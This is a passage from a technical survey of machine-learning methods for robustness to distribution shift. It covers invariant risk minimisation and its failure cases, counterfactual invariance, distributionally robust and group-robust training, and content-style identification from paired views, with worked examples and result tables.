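Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that occurs with only two binary inputs and persists when more environments are added. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped with probability α in every environment. X₂ is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped with probability β, which depends on the environment. This setup simplifies Colored MNIST, a test from Arjovsky and colleagues in which a handwritten digit's shape and colour both predict the label, but the link between colour and label changes across environments.

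With α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, IRMv1 with an infinite penalty correctly finds the predictor X₁/2. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25 it does not. To see why, write the predictor as aX₁ + bX₂ and let c = 1 − 2α and k = 1 − 2β. The constraint E[Φ²] = E[ΦY] becomes

a² + b² + 2abck = ac + bk.

Both sides are linear in k, so if the equation holds in two environments, it holds in all of them, and further environments add no constraint. Comparing coefficients gives either b = 0 or a = 1/(2c) with b² = 1/2 − 1/(4c²). The second solution exists if α is below about 0.146, that is, if the core feature is a strong predictor. For α = 0.1, the weights are a = 0.625 and b = ±0.33. The solution with positive b has the lower training loss, so the method selects it.

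| Squared loss, halved | Pooled | Full IRM (0.8X₁) | IRMv1, infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.9 (link reversed) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Increasing λ makes the result worse here, because the fit moves gradually from the pooled predictor to one that relies more on X₂. Full IRM would reject this predictor. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, it predicts 0.29, whereas the mean of Y is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. The gradient penalty does not detect the discrepancy because it only measures whether rescaling all predictions together would improve the fit. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether the two terms of their objective rule out all non-invariant predictors, and this example shows that they do not.

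The result partly supports the original idea, since two different environments are enough for full IRM in this problem. Kamath and colleagues extend this to all problems with finitely many inputs and labels in which the probabilities depend analytically on the environment's parameters. An analytic function's behaviour on a small region determines it everywhere, so almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside the range seen in training.

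Even full IRM can choose the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues give a case where 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are both invariant. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second, although its loss rises towards 0.50 as θ approaches its maximum of 1/3. The difference is small, but it shows that an invariant predictor's risk can still vary across environments.

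Exact constraints are also fragile with limited data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns a good predictor and changed the flipping probabilities by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling error might. After the change, only the constant predictor 0 satisfied the IRMv1 constraint exactly. A finite penalty avoids this abrupt collapse, but there is no established rule for choosing its weight λ.

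### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of causation

Veitch and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with tests in which someone alters an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Let Z be an attribute such as the hospital, and X(z) the input that would have resulted if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Usually only one version of each input exists, so developers can't check this directly, but they can check its statistical consequences, which depend on the causal structure.

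Let W be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on W. Suppose Z and Y are associated because they share a cause.

- If the label causes the input, W is related to Z only through Y. The prediction must therefore be independent of Z given Y.
- If the input causes the label, W is independent of Z, and so is the prediction. They are generally dependent given Y, because among cases with the same label, a low W suggests that the other causes of Y were high.

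Using the wrong condition can remove core information. In the running example, the label Y causes the input. If the mean of Y is 0.5 in one clinic and −0.5 in the other, the core-only prediction C/2 has means of 0.25 and −0.25. Requiring predictions to be independent of the clinic would rule out C/2, although its distribution given Y is the same in both clinics.

The correct condition solves the two-environment example where V-REx fails. Given Y, the prediction has mean (a + kb)Y, which is the same at k = 1 and k = 0.5 only if b = 0. This works because C has the same distribution given Y in both environments. When that distribution differs, as in Mahajan and colleagues' example with an offset, matching given the label can select an unstable feature. Independence is also necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so Veitch and colleagues claim only partial counterfactual invariance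 for predictors trained to satisfy it.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, connect the idea to robust risk for clinical notes from several sources. If the label becomes more or less common within each source, a counterfactually invariant predictor keeps the same risk, provided that the overall distribution of the label does not change. When the input causes the label, this also requires that the source have no effect on the label itself. For training, they use independence given the label in both causal directions. By the reasoning above, this is not generally the right condition when the input causes the label and the source and label share another cause.

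### Without environment labels

Most data sets have no environment labels, and a variant of the two-bit problem shows why these labels can't be inferred without further information. Let X₁ flip with probability 0.25 in both of two equally large environments, and let X₂ flip with probability 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. In the pooled data, each input flips with probability 0.25, and the two are independent given the label. Swapping X₁ and X₂ leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so no algorithm can determine from these data which input is stable.

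Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove a general impossibility result of this kind in *ZIN*. They also give conditions under which auxiliary information, such as the time or place of each observation, can replace the missing labels. This information has to reveal how the unstable relationship varies. In the two-bit variant, a date would help if one environment came before the other, but not if examples from both arrived in random order.

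### Finding an invariant predictor

Environment labels make the problem solvable in principle, but the search can still take too long. With 20 inputs, invariant causal prediction has about a million subsets to test. IRMv1 avoids this search, but its objective is non-convex. For linear predictors with squared loss, each environment restricts the weights to an ellipsoid, and these ellipsoids can intersect in separate pieces. In the two-environment example, they intersect at three points, (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (−1/7, 6/7), and gradient descent may end up near any of them.

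A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction* that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so particular data sets may be much easier. Gu and colleagues also propose an efficient method that works under additional conditions.

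*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a repair that swaps the prediction and the label in IRM's condition. It requires the mean prediction given the label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in every environment. In the running example, this removes style with only two environments. The paper compares the two principles on one regression task and three classification tasks. Trained with an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 had a test risk of 0.69 on all three classification tasks. That is the loss from always giving both classes a probability of 1/2, so the penalty had apparently removed all useful information.

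A different optimiser, the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, improved IRMv1 on three of the four tasks. With the same optimiser, the reversed condition did better still:

| Test risk | Regression | Classification | Colored MNIST (a) | Colored MNIST (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
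| Reversed condition, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Optimisation problems thus explained part of IRMv1's poor performance, but IRMv1 still lagged behind after optimisation improved. The reversed condition also has a weakness: it penalises the core-only predictor when the mean of the core features given the label differs between hospitals, for instance because one hospital sees more advanced cases of the same disease.

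## Worst-case and group-robust training

With invariance penalties, the analyst uses the training data to infer how later data may differ, and the guarantees fail if the assumed structure is wrong. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the analyst instead chooses a set of possible test distributions in advance and picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that set, called the robust risk. If the later data come from a distribution in the set, the predictor's risk can't exceed its robust risk. This guarantee needs no causal model or explanation of why style changed. However, it is difficult to choose a set that contains the change that actually happens and is still small enough to leave a useful predictor.

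### Sets that reweight the training data

A common choice is the set of all distributions within some divergence of the training distribution P. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(q/p)],

where q/p is the ratio of the two densities. The function φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. Q must have probability zero wherever P does. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the training as a game in which an adversary reweights the losses within a budget and the learner minimises the reweighted loss.

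Reweighting can change how common an image is, but it can't add images that the training distribution lacks. If a clinic took all its training photographs under white light, no distribution in a divergence ball includes photographs under yellow light. Even when the training data thinly cover the new style values, the divergence grows very fast with the size of the shift. In the running example, a constant style shift δ has a chi-square divergence of exp(4δ²) − 1, which is 1.7 for δ = 0.5, 54 for δ = 1 and almost nine million for δ = 2. The divergence is infinite for the reversed link.

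A larger radius doesn't help in this example if all variables are Gaussian. Every linear predictor's error is then normal with mean zero, so the distribution of squared error differs between predictors only in its scale R. Because the worst-case risk depends only on the distribution of the losses, it equals R times a factor that depends on the radius but not on the predictor's weights. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ up to 2, this factor is 1 + √(2ρ). The pooled fit (1/6, 2/3) minimises R, so it also minimises the worst-case risk for every radius.

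Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. Suppose a classifier gets a share e of the training cases wrong. An adversary who wants to raise the error rate moves weight from the correct cases to the wrong ones, and with a chi-square budget ρ the error rate becomes

e + √(ρe(1 − e)),

or 1 if the budget is large enough. With ρ = 1, an error rate of 10% becomes 40% and one of 20% becomes 60%. This function increases with e until it reaches 1, so the classifier with the fewest training errors also has the lowest worst-case error. In practice, developers train with smooth losses such as logistic loss, which could in principle lead to a different classifier. But Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, robust training with common losses of this kind still leads to the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution. They attribute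 this to the losses used in classification and to a set of distributions that is too flexible, and they recommend adding structural assumptions about the shift.

### Sets that move the inputs

A Wasserstein ball allows the inputs themselves to change, at a cost that depends on how far they move. It can therefore contain images unlike any in the training data. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, show that for linear regression with squared loss this kind of robustness is the same as a penalty on the size of the weights. Suppose the labels stay fixed and the inputs may move by Δ with E‖Δ‖² ≤ ρ. For a predictor Xᵀβ with training risk R, the worst risk over the ball is exactly

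(√R + √ρ · ‖β‖)².

If e is the prediction error before the move, the error afterwards is e − βᵀΔ. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, and |βᵀΔ| is at most ‖β‖ · ‖Δ‖, which gives the upper bound. The adversary reaches it by moving each input along −β in proportion to its error. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other penalties. If distance is the largest change in any single input variable, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the square-root lasso, a standard method for sparse regression. For logistic regression, if the limit is on the average distance moved instead of the average squared distance, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ρ‖β‖.

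In the running example, the minimiser solves the same equations as ordinary ridge regression with penalty r(a² + b²), where r = √(ρR)/‖β‖. These equations are

(1 + r)a = 1 − a − b = (0.25 + r)b,

so b/a = (1 + r)/(0.25 + r). The ratio falls from 4 towards 1 as r grows, but it never reaches 1, and the style weight always exceeds the core weight.

| Ridge strength r | Root mean square movement allowed | Weights on C, S | Risk as in training | Risk, link reversed |
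|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.21, 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Because b is larger than a, the risk under reversal is above 1 for every r, which is worse than always guessing 0. The reversal moves S by −2Y, a mean squared shift of E[4Y²] = 4, so the ball includes it once ρ reaches 4. But from ρ = 2 onward, the adversary can move both inputs by −Y and remove all their association with the label, so the most robust predictor is already 0 before the ball includes the reversal. Shen and colleagues make this criticism more generally. If the real shifts go in one direction, a ball has to be very large to reach them, and it then guards against many distributions that will never occur.

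A ball that treats all directions alike also depends on the units of measurement. If we record S in units ten times as large, its values become ten times smaller, so the same ball allows physical changes in style ten times as large. The ratio b/a becomes (1 + r)/(0.25 + 100r), which is about 0.02 at r = 1. Units are commonly chosen by standardising the inputs, but this does not identify which input is style.

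If the analyst knows which direction is style, a small ball is enough. When only S can change, the penalty is √ρ · |b|, and the core-only fit (1/2, 0) is optimal once ρ reaches 0.5. Its risk stays at 0.5 for all larger radii, including those that contain the reversal. CoRe's shift class has this form, and CoRe gets the style directions and their scale from repeated examples.

Much of the literature chooses the radius to protect against sampling error rather than distribution shift. Blanchet and colleagues, for example, choose the smallest ball that, with 95% confidence, contains a distribution whose best fit is the true coefficients. In the regression problem above, the resulting ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the estimator approaches the pooled fit as n grows. Protecting against a new scanner requires a radius that does not shrink as the training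 set grows, and the training sample can't determine it.

### Balls shaped by a representation

Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let outside knowledge decide which movements are cheap. Their method, READ, takes directions θ₁, …, θ_m that summarise the useful information in the inputs. These might be the main components of a large unlabelled data set or coefficients from related prediction tasks. The cost of moving an input by Δ is

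‖Δ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ(θⱼᵀΔ)².

When λⱼ is large, the ball allows little change along θⱼ, so the estimator can put weight on that direction with little penalty. Wang and colleagues say that this weighting reflects a belief that the representation is relatively stable and that other components are more likely to shift between populations. An invariance method would instead try to learn which components are stable from differences between environments.

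With θ = (1, 0), which marks C as the trusted direction, the penalty in the running example is √ρ · √(a²/(1 + λ) + b²). At λ = 0 this penalty corresponds to the ordinary ball, and as λ goes to infinity it corresponds to the ball in which only style can move. If θ instead comes from a regression at another hospital with the same lamps, it points along the pooled weights, in the direction (1, 4). With infinite λ, the pooled fit then has no penalty, and READ returns it for every radius.

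This could easily happen with a learned representation. The pathology embeddings that Grisi and colleagues tested predicted the medical centre about as well as they predicted the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues choose the λⱼ by cross-validation, which should help to discard uninformative directions. In the running example, though, style is the more informative feature in the current population, so cross-validation on that population gives no reason to distrust it. Wang and colleagues' theoretical result for future populations concerns how often confidence regions contain the new coefficients, assuming that those coefficients shift mainly outside the representation.

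### Group DRO

Another way to keep the set small is to build it from parts of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this approach, called group DRO, for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They assume the training distribution is a mixture of m known groups P₁, …, P_m and allow the test distribution to be any mixture of these groups. A typical group is a combination of label and style, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Training requires knowing the group of every example, but the trained predictor can be used without this information.

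The risk under a mixture with shares q₁, …, q_m is q₁R₁ + … + q_mR_m, where R_g is the risk in group g. No weighted average can exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group. Group DRO therefore minimises

max { R₁, …, R_m }.

The resulting guarantee covers any change in group proportions, even one that leaves a single group, but not changes within a group.

The algorithm keeps a current set of group weights q and repeats three steps:

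1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group g.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η a step size, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the predictor's parameters, scaled by q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, which gives them more influence on the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses with bounded values and gradients, they prove that the gap between their algorithm's worst-case risk and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Its running time was within 5% of that of ordinary training.

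Suppose the groups in the running example differ in the strength k of the style link, so that S = kY + ε, with k = 1 in the first group and k = 0.5 in the second. Y is harder to predict in the second group. The best fit for that group alone is (1/3, 2/3), which has risk 1/3 there and 2/9 in the first group. No other fit has a lower risk in the second group, so none has a lower maximum risk, and this fit is the group DRO solution.

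| Groups declared | Weights on C, S | Worst risk among declared groups | Risk, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and 0.5 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| k = 1 and 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| k = 1, 0.5 and −1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding a reversed group puts the reversal in the declared set, and group DRO then ignores style. Adding a group in which style is unrelated to the label has the same effect here, because the core-only predictor fits that group best. The guarantee for the groups at k = 1 and 0 does not cover the reversal, so group DRO's low risk there is incidental. On the groups at k = 1 and 0.5, V-REx with an infinite penalty gave (0.36, 0.86), which is worse than group DRO in both groups and under the reversal.

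For convex losses, some fixed reweighting of the groups gives the same answer as group DRO. In the first row of the table, that reweighting puts all the weight on the group at k = 0.5. Finding the right weights generally requires solving the robust problem first, and common rules, such as weighting all groups equally, can give the wrong ones. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which no weights reproduce the robust solution. The robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighted fit has a worst loss of 1.0.

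### Why large networks needed regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in 2019 on three data sets, using a ResNet50 image network and the language model BERT. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Hair color is correlated with gender, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are correlated with contradiction.

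| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, trained to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Pooled, strong ridge penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong ridge penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Pooled, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

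With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two data sets. Both methods had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so even the largest group loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. The errors appeared only on new examples from the rare groups.

A strong ridge penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, and under pooled training the errors fall on the rare group. With the ridge penalty on Waterbirds, pooled training had a training accuracy of 35.7% in the worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation made pooled training much less accurate in the worst group but made group DRO much more accurate there. On MultiNLI, a stronger ridge penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

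Some overfitting remained even with the ridge penalty. In the smallest Waterbirds group, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C a tuning constant, so that training concentrates more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points.

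In a broader search over settings, they also compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often. Equal sampling came close on the image tasks (88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds, and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both pooled training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%), apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

All these results concern groups that were present in training. They show that group DRO can prevent a network from relying on a correlation the developer already knows about, but they provide no evidence about new groups, such as birds in front of a third kind of background.

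### Training without group labels

Forming these groups requires a record of style. Without one, training can instead protect every subgroup above a certain size by minimising the worst-fraction loss, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. The risk of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data can't exceed this loss, so minimising it limits the risk of every such group without identifying any of them.

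Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a chi-square ball for the same purpose. They were concerned that users abandon a service that works badly for them, leaving even less data about their group for the next round of training. In their simulation of two equally large groups, pooled training started out fair, but after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data.

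A published result shows that a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is large enough to cover every group if the smallest has share α. A radius of 1/α − 1 is also enough, because the density ratio between a group and the whole population is at most 1/α, which limits the group's chi-square divergence to 1/α − 1. If the smallest group is 10% of the population, this reduces the radius from 81 to 9.

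These bounds are most useful when losses differ much more between groups than within them, as Hashimoto and colleagues note. The running example does not meet this condition. When the link is reversed in a tenth of the training data, the pooled fit has risk 1.37 in the reversed group, compared with 0.50 for the core-only fit. With Gaussian variables, however, the worst-fraction loss, averaged over the largest tenth of losses, is lower for the pooled fit (1.85) than for the core-only fit (2.20), even though the reversed group makes up exactly a tenth of the data. Many of the largest losses come from ordinary noise in the core feature, and these outweigh the core-only fit's benefit to the reversed group.

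Another approach uses a first model's mistakes to guess for which examples the style link fails. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which each training example the first misclassified appears λ_up times. An older method, Learning from Failure, trains both models together and deliberately biases the first towards easy examples. Both methods assume that a model learns the style link first, so that its early mistakes are mostly cases where the link fails.

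A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the label is −1 or 1, a style bit agrees with it in 90% of cases, a core bit agrees in 75%, and their errors are independent. The first model follows the style bit and is wrong in 10% of cases. With λ_up = 9, the style bit is right and wrong equally often in the new data, so the second model follows the core bit and is right in 75% of cases however the style bit shifts.

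Swapping the two accuracies makes the core bit 90% accurate and the style bit 75% accurate. The first model then follows the core bit. Repeating its mistakes nine times removes the association between the core bit and the label, so the second model follows the style bit. If the association between the style bit and the label reverses, the second model's accuracy falls from 75% to 25%, while the first model's would have stayed at 90%.

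A validation set with group labels would reveal the problem, because the second model would fail on every example where style and label disagree. The developer could then choose λ_up = 1, which is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found such labels essential for tuning. When tuned with these labels, their method raised worst-group accuracy over pooled training by an average of 16.2 percentage points on four data sets and closed 75% of the gap between pooled training and group DRO. It also did substantially better than worst-fraction training.

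The method therefore reduces the amount of labelling but still requires someone to know what style is. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes a related shortcut, in which retraining only the last layer of a network on held-out data with groups of equal size gives results similar to group DRO. This also needs group labels, but only for the held-out data. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result for environment labels explains why some extra information is necessary.

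### Using inputs from the new environment

Group DRO mixes joint distributions of inputs and labels. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume the developer also has many unlabelled inputs from the target population. They keep the target's input distribution fixed and allow any mixture of the training sources' distributions of the label given the input. If all sources have the same input distribution as the target, the method coincides with group DRO.

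In their simulation, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and pooled training, whatever the share of each source in the training data. They measured the same risk that their method minimises, so the simulation tests how much the target inputs help when the declared set is right. They also show that ordinary confidence intervals can fail, for example when the sources are very similar and the data barely determine the worst mixture, and they propose a perturbation method that remains valid in such cases.

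Guo and colleagues interpret the result as a predictor based on features that are consistently predictive across the sources. This sounds close to invariance, but in the running example these features can include style. With Gaussian variables, the expected label is C/6 + 2S/3 in the source with k = 1 and C/3 + 2S/3 in the source with k = 0.5, so the style weight is 2/3 in both sources and in every mixture of them. With squared loss and unlabelled inputs from a clinic where the link is reversed, the method still returns (1/3, 2/3), with a true risk of 2.0. The inputs from that clinic show a negative correlation between C and S that neither source has. The method uses this information to determine which inputs matter, but can't detect from it that the old relationship between inputs and labels no longer holds.

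### How far the protection extends

DRO methods guarantee a maximum risk only for the declared set. Invariance penalties can extend their guarantee beyond the training environments, but only if the assumed structure holds. Shen and colleagues show that, for linear models, if the noise in one environment is at least as large as in all others in every direction, group DRO protects against noise up to the level in that environment. Group DRO has no parameter for extending this protection, whereas DRIG can cover larger noise by increasing γ.

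In the flickering-lamp example, style noise has variance 0.25 in one clinic and 0.75 in the other. Group DRO fits the second clinic and gives (0.30, 0.40), whereas DRIG with γ = 10 gives (0.42, 0.15) and covers variances up to 2.75.

| Variance of style noise in use | Risk of group DRO | Risk of DRIG, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2.75 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

DRIG has lower risk at the higher variance because its model correctly assumes that the flicker can become stronger without changing anything else. Group DRO has lower risk at the noise level in the training data, and its guarantee there does not require that assumption.

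The limits of a declared set are clearest when some combinations of label and style never occur in training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses an extreme case with two classes, two styles and normally distributed features, in which each class appears with only one style. The two observed groups have equal error, and error is higher on the unseen combinations whenever the classifier relies on style in the direction of its association with the label in training. A fit that minimises the average of two group risks also minimises the larger one if the two risks are equal at that fit. Group DRO on the observed groups would then return the pooled fit, even if that fit does badly on the missing combinations.

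## Do the guarantees hold for deep networks?

Most exact guarantees for invariance-based estimators concern linear predictors. CoRe's theorem for unlimited shifts covers logistic regression, and the theorems for anchor regression and DRIG cover linear models with squared loss. Deep networks don't satisfy these assumptions. They also have enough parameters to fit every training example, so a penalty near zero on the training data is weak evidence that it will stay near zero on new data. Sceptics add that invariance-based methods rarely beat pooled training in careful comparisons. However, newer theorems cover some nonlinear models, and CoRe greatly reduced errors after a shift in image experiments.

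### The case for pooled training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) is the usual reference for the sceptical view. In it, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed from seven image collections. Each collection has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and one environment at a time serves as the test set. When every method used the same networks, data augmentation and tuning budget, none beat pooled training by a substantial margin on average. Kostin and colleagues still described much the same pattern in 2025.

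Work on the last layer of a network also supports the sceptics. If retraining only this layer can match group DRO, as in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, the network must already have learned the core features during pooled training but given them the wrong weights. Suppose a pooled network in the running example outputs C and S separately and then applies the weights (1/6, 2/3). Refitting only these two weights on data in which half of the examples have the reversed link gives (1/2, 0).

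In practice, an invariance penalty also requires identifiers or environment labels, a penalty weight and often careful optimisation. A developer could instead put the same effort into collecting images from more scanners, or start from a larger pretrained model. Either could weaken the link between the label and many style features at once, including features nobody had thought of.

These arguments are weakest where good features still contain a lot of style, as in the pathology models that Grisi and colleagues examined. Retraining the last layer helps there only if someone can supply data that breaks the link between style and label. Average accuracy across benchmark environments also differs from robust risk. If a new environment changes style only a little, pooled training should do better. In the running example, it has a lower risk than the core-only fit for every constant shift up to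 0.87.

### Recovering core features from paired views

Most theorems about nonlinear models concern representations, not predictors. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that learn from unlabelled images. Such a network receives two versions of an image, for instance with different crops or colours, and learns to produce similar outputs for both. The paper uses "content" for the latent features that stay the same across the two versions and "style" for those that may change.

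In their model, an image is x = f(c, s), where c is content and s is style. The second version is x̃ = f(c, s̃). The encoder g, which turns an image into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over all possible values. Up to a constant factor, the first term is CoRe's variance penalty, applied to a representation instead of the prediction. Without the entropy term, an encoder that gives every image the same output would be a perfect solution. CoRe avoids this because the training loss rewards predictions that differ between classes.

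The theorem states that every smooth encoder that minimises this objective has the form g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The encoder then contains all the information about content and no other information. The conditions are:

- f is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is also smooth.
- The latent features have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere in their space.
- Every style feature changes in some pairs, and the possible changes include all sufficiently small ones.
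- The analyst knows the number of content features.

Content and style may depend on each other, and content may cause style. This matters because the style features that undermine robustness are exactly those related to the label.

The proof constructs an encoder that depends only on content and has evenly distributed outputs. This encoder gives both members of each pair the same output and has the highest possible entropy, so every minimiser must have both properties. Suppose that a minimiser depended on style at some point. Because all the functions are smooth, it would depend on style in a whole region around that point, and some pairs in that region would have different outputs, which contradicts the first property. Evenly distributed outputs then imply that h is invertible.

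In CoRe's linear theorem, q independent style differences are enough to determine the whole predictor. A nonlinear encoder can behave differently in different regions of the input space, so the pairs must cover every region. The theorem for nonlinear encoders therefore assumes unlimited data and exact minimization of the objective.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with five content and five style features. They then tried to predict the true features from the learned representation and scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained.

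| Simulated data | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|
| All style features change, all features independent | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style feature changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Same, with dependence within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Same, and content also causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

When content causes style, a representation containing only content can predict style well, so an R² of 0.80 for style is not necessarily a failure. In the running example, C explains 40% of the variance of S even though its noise is unrelated to style. Predicting style from a representation therefore can't distinguish leaked style from ordinary correlation. Measuring how much the output changes when only style changes is more informative.

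Other ways of checking these theorems have similar problems. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric for the recovery of latent features fails in at least one common setting. Each metric relies on assumptions about the distribution of the features, their number and the sample size.

### When the pairs come from real images

The theorem describes changes to latent features, but developers normally edit pixels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared the two on rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, colours and rotations. They edited the finished image in some runs, and changed the latent features and rendered the object again in others.

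| Difference between the two versions | Accuracy for object class | R² for object position | R² for background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Latent colours changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Latent rotations changed | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

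With small crops alone, the representation predicted the background colour almost perfectly, but it predicted the object class no better than guessing among seven classes. Two crops of an image usually share the background colour but may show different parts of the object, or none of it. Background colour was therefore content in the theorem's terms, although it would be a dangerous style feature for an animal classifier whose training photographs link species to habitat. The theorem guarantees recovery of whatever the pairs hold constant, and the developer still has to make sure that this is what the label depends on.

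Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* that edited pixels are a poor substitute for natural variation. For instance, brightening a whole image does not reproduce how light falls on different objects indoors and outdoors. Neighbouring video frames vary more realistically, but their content also changes. A car may turn left or right between two frames, and an encoder that must give both frames similar outputs tends to discard the car's direction. This is the nonlinear version of a problem CoRe has when paired examples differ slightly in their core features.

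Zhang and colleagues' method adds a variable that describes what changed between the two inputs, and penalises it for carrying too much information. They report better results than existing methods on simulated data, images and videos. They also prove that when an encoder maps an unbounded latent space onto a sphere, as many do, the typical change in output from a latent change of a given size depends on the starting point. A single penalty weight therefore can't treat the same change in style equally everywhere.

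Other recent theorems relax different conditions. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses data from several domains and does not require the latent features to be statistically independent, but the distribution of style must differ enough between domains. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) does not assume unlimited data and gives results for finite samples and few environments, but only for linear models.

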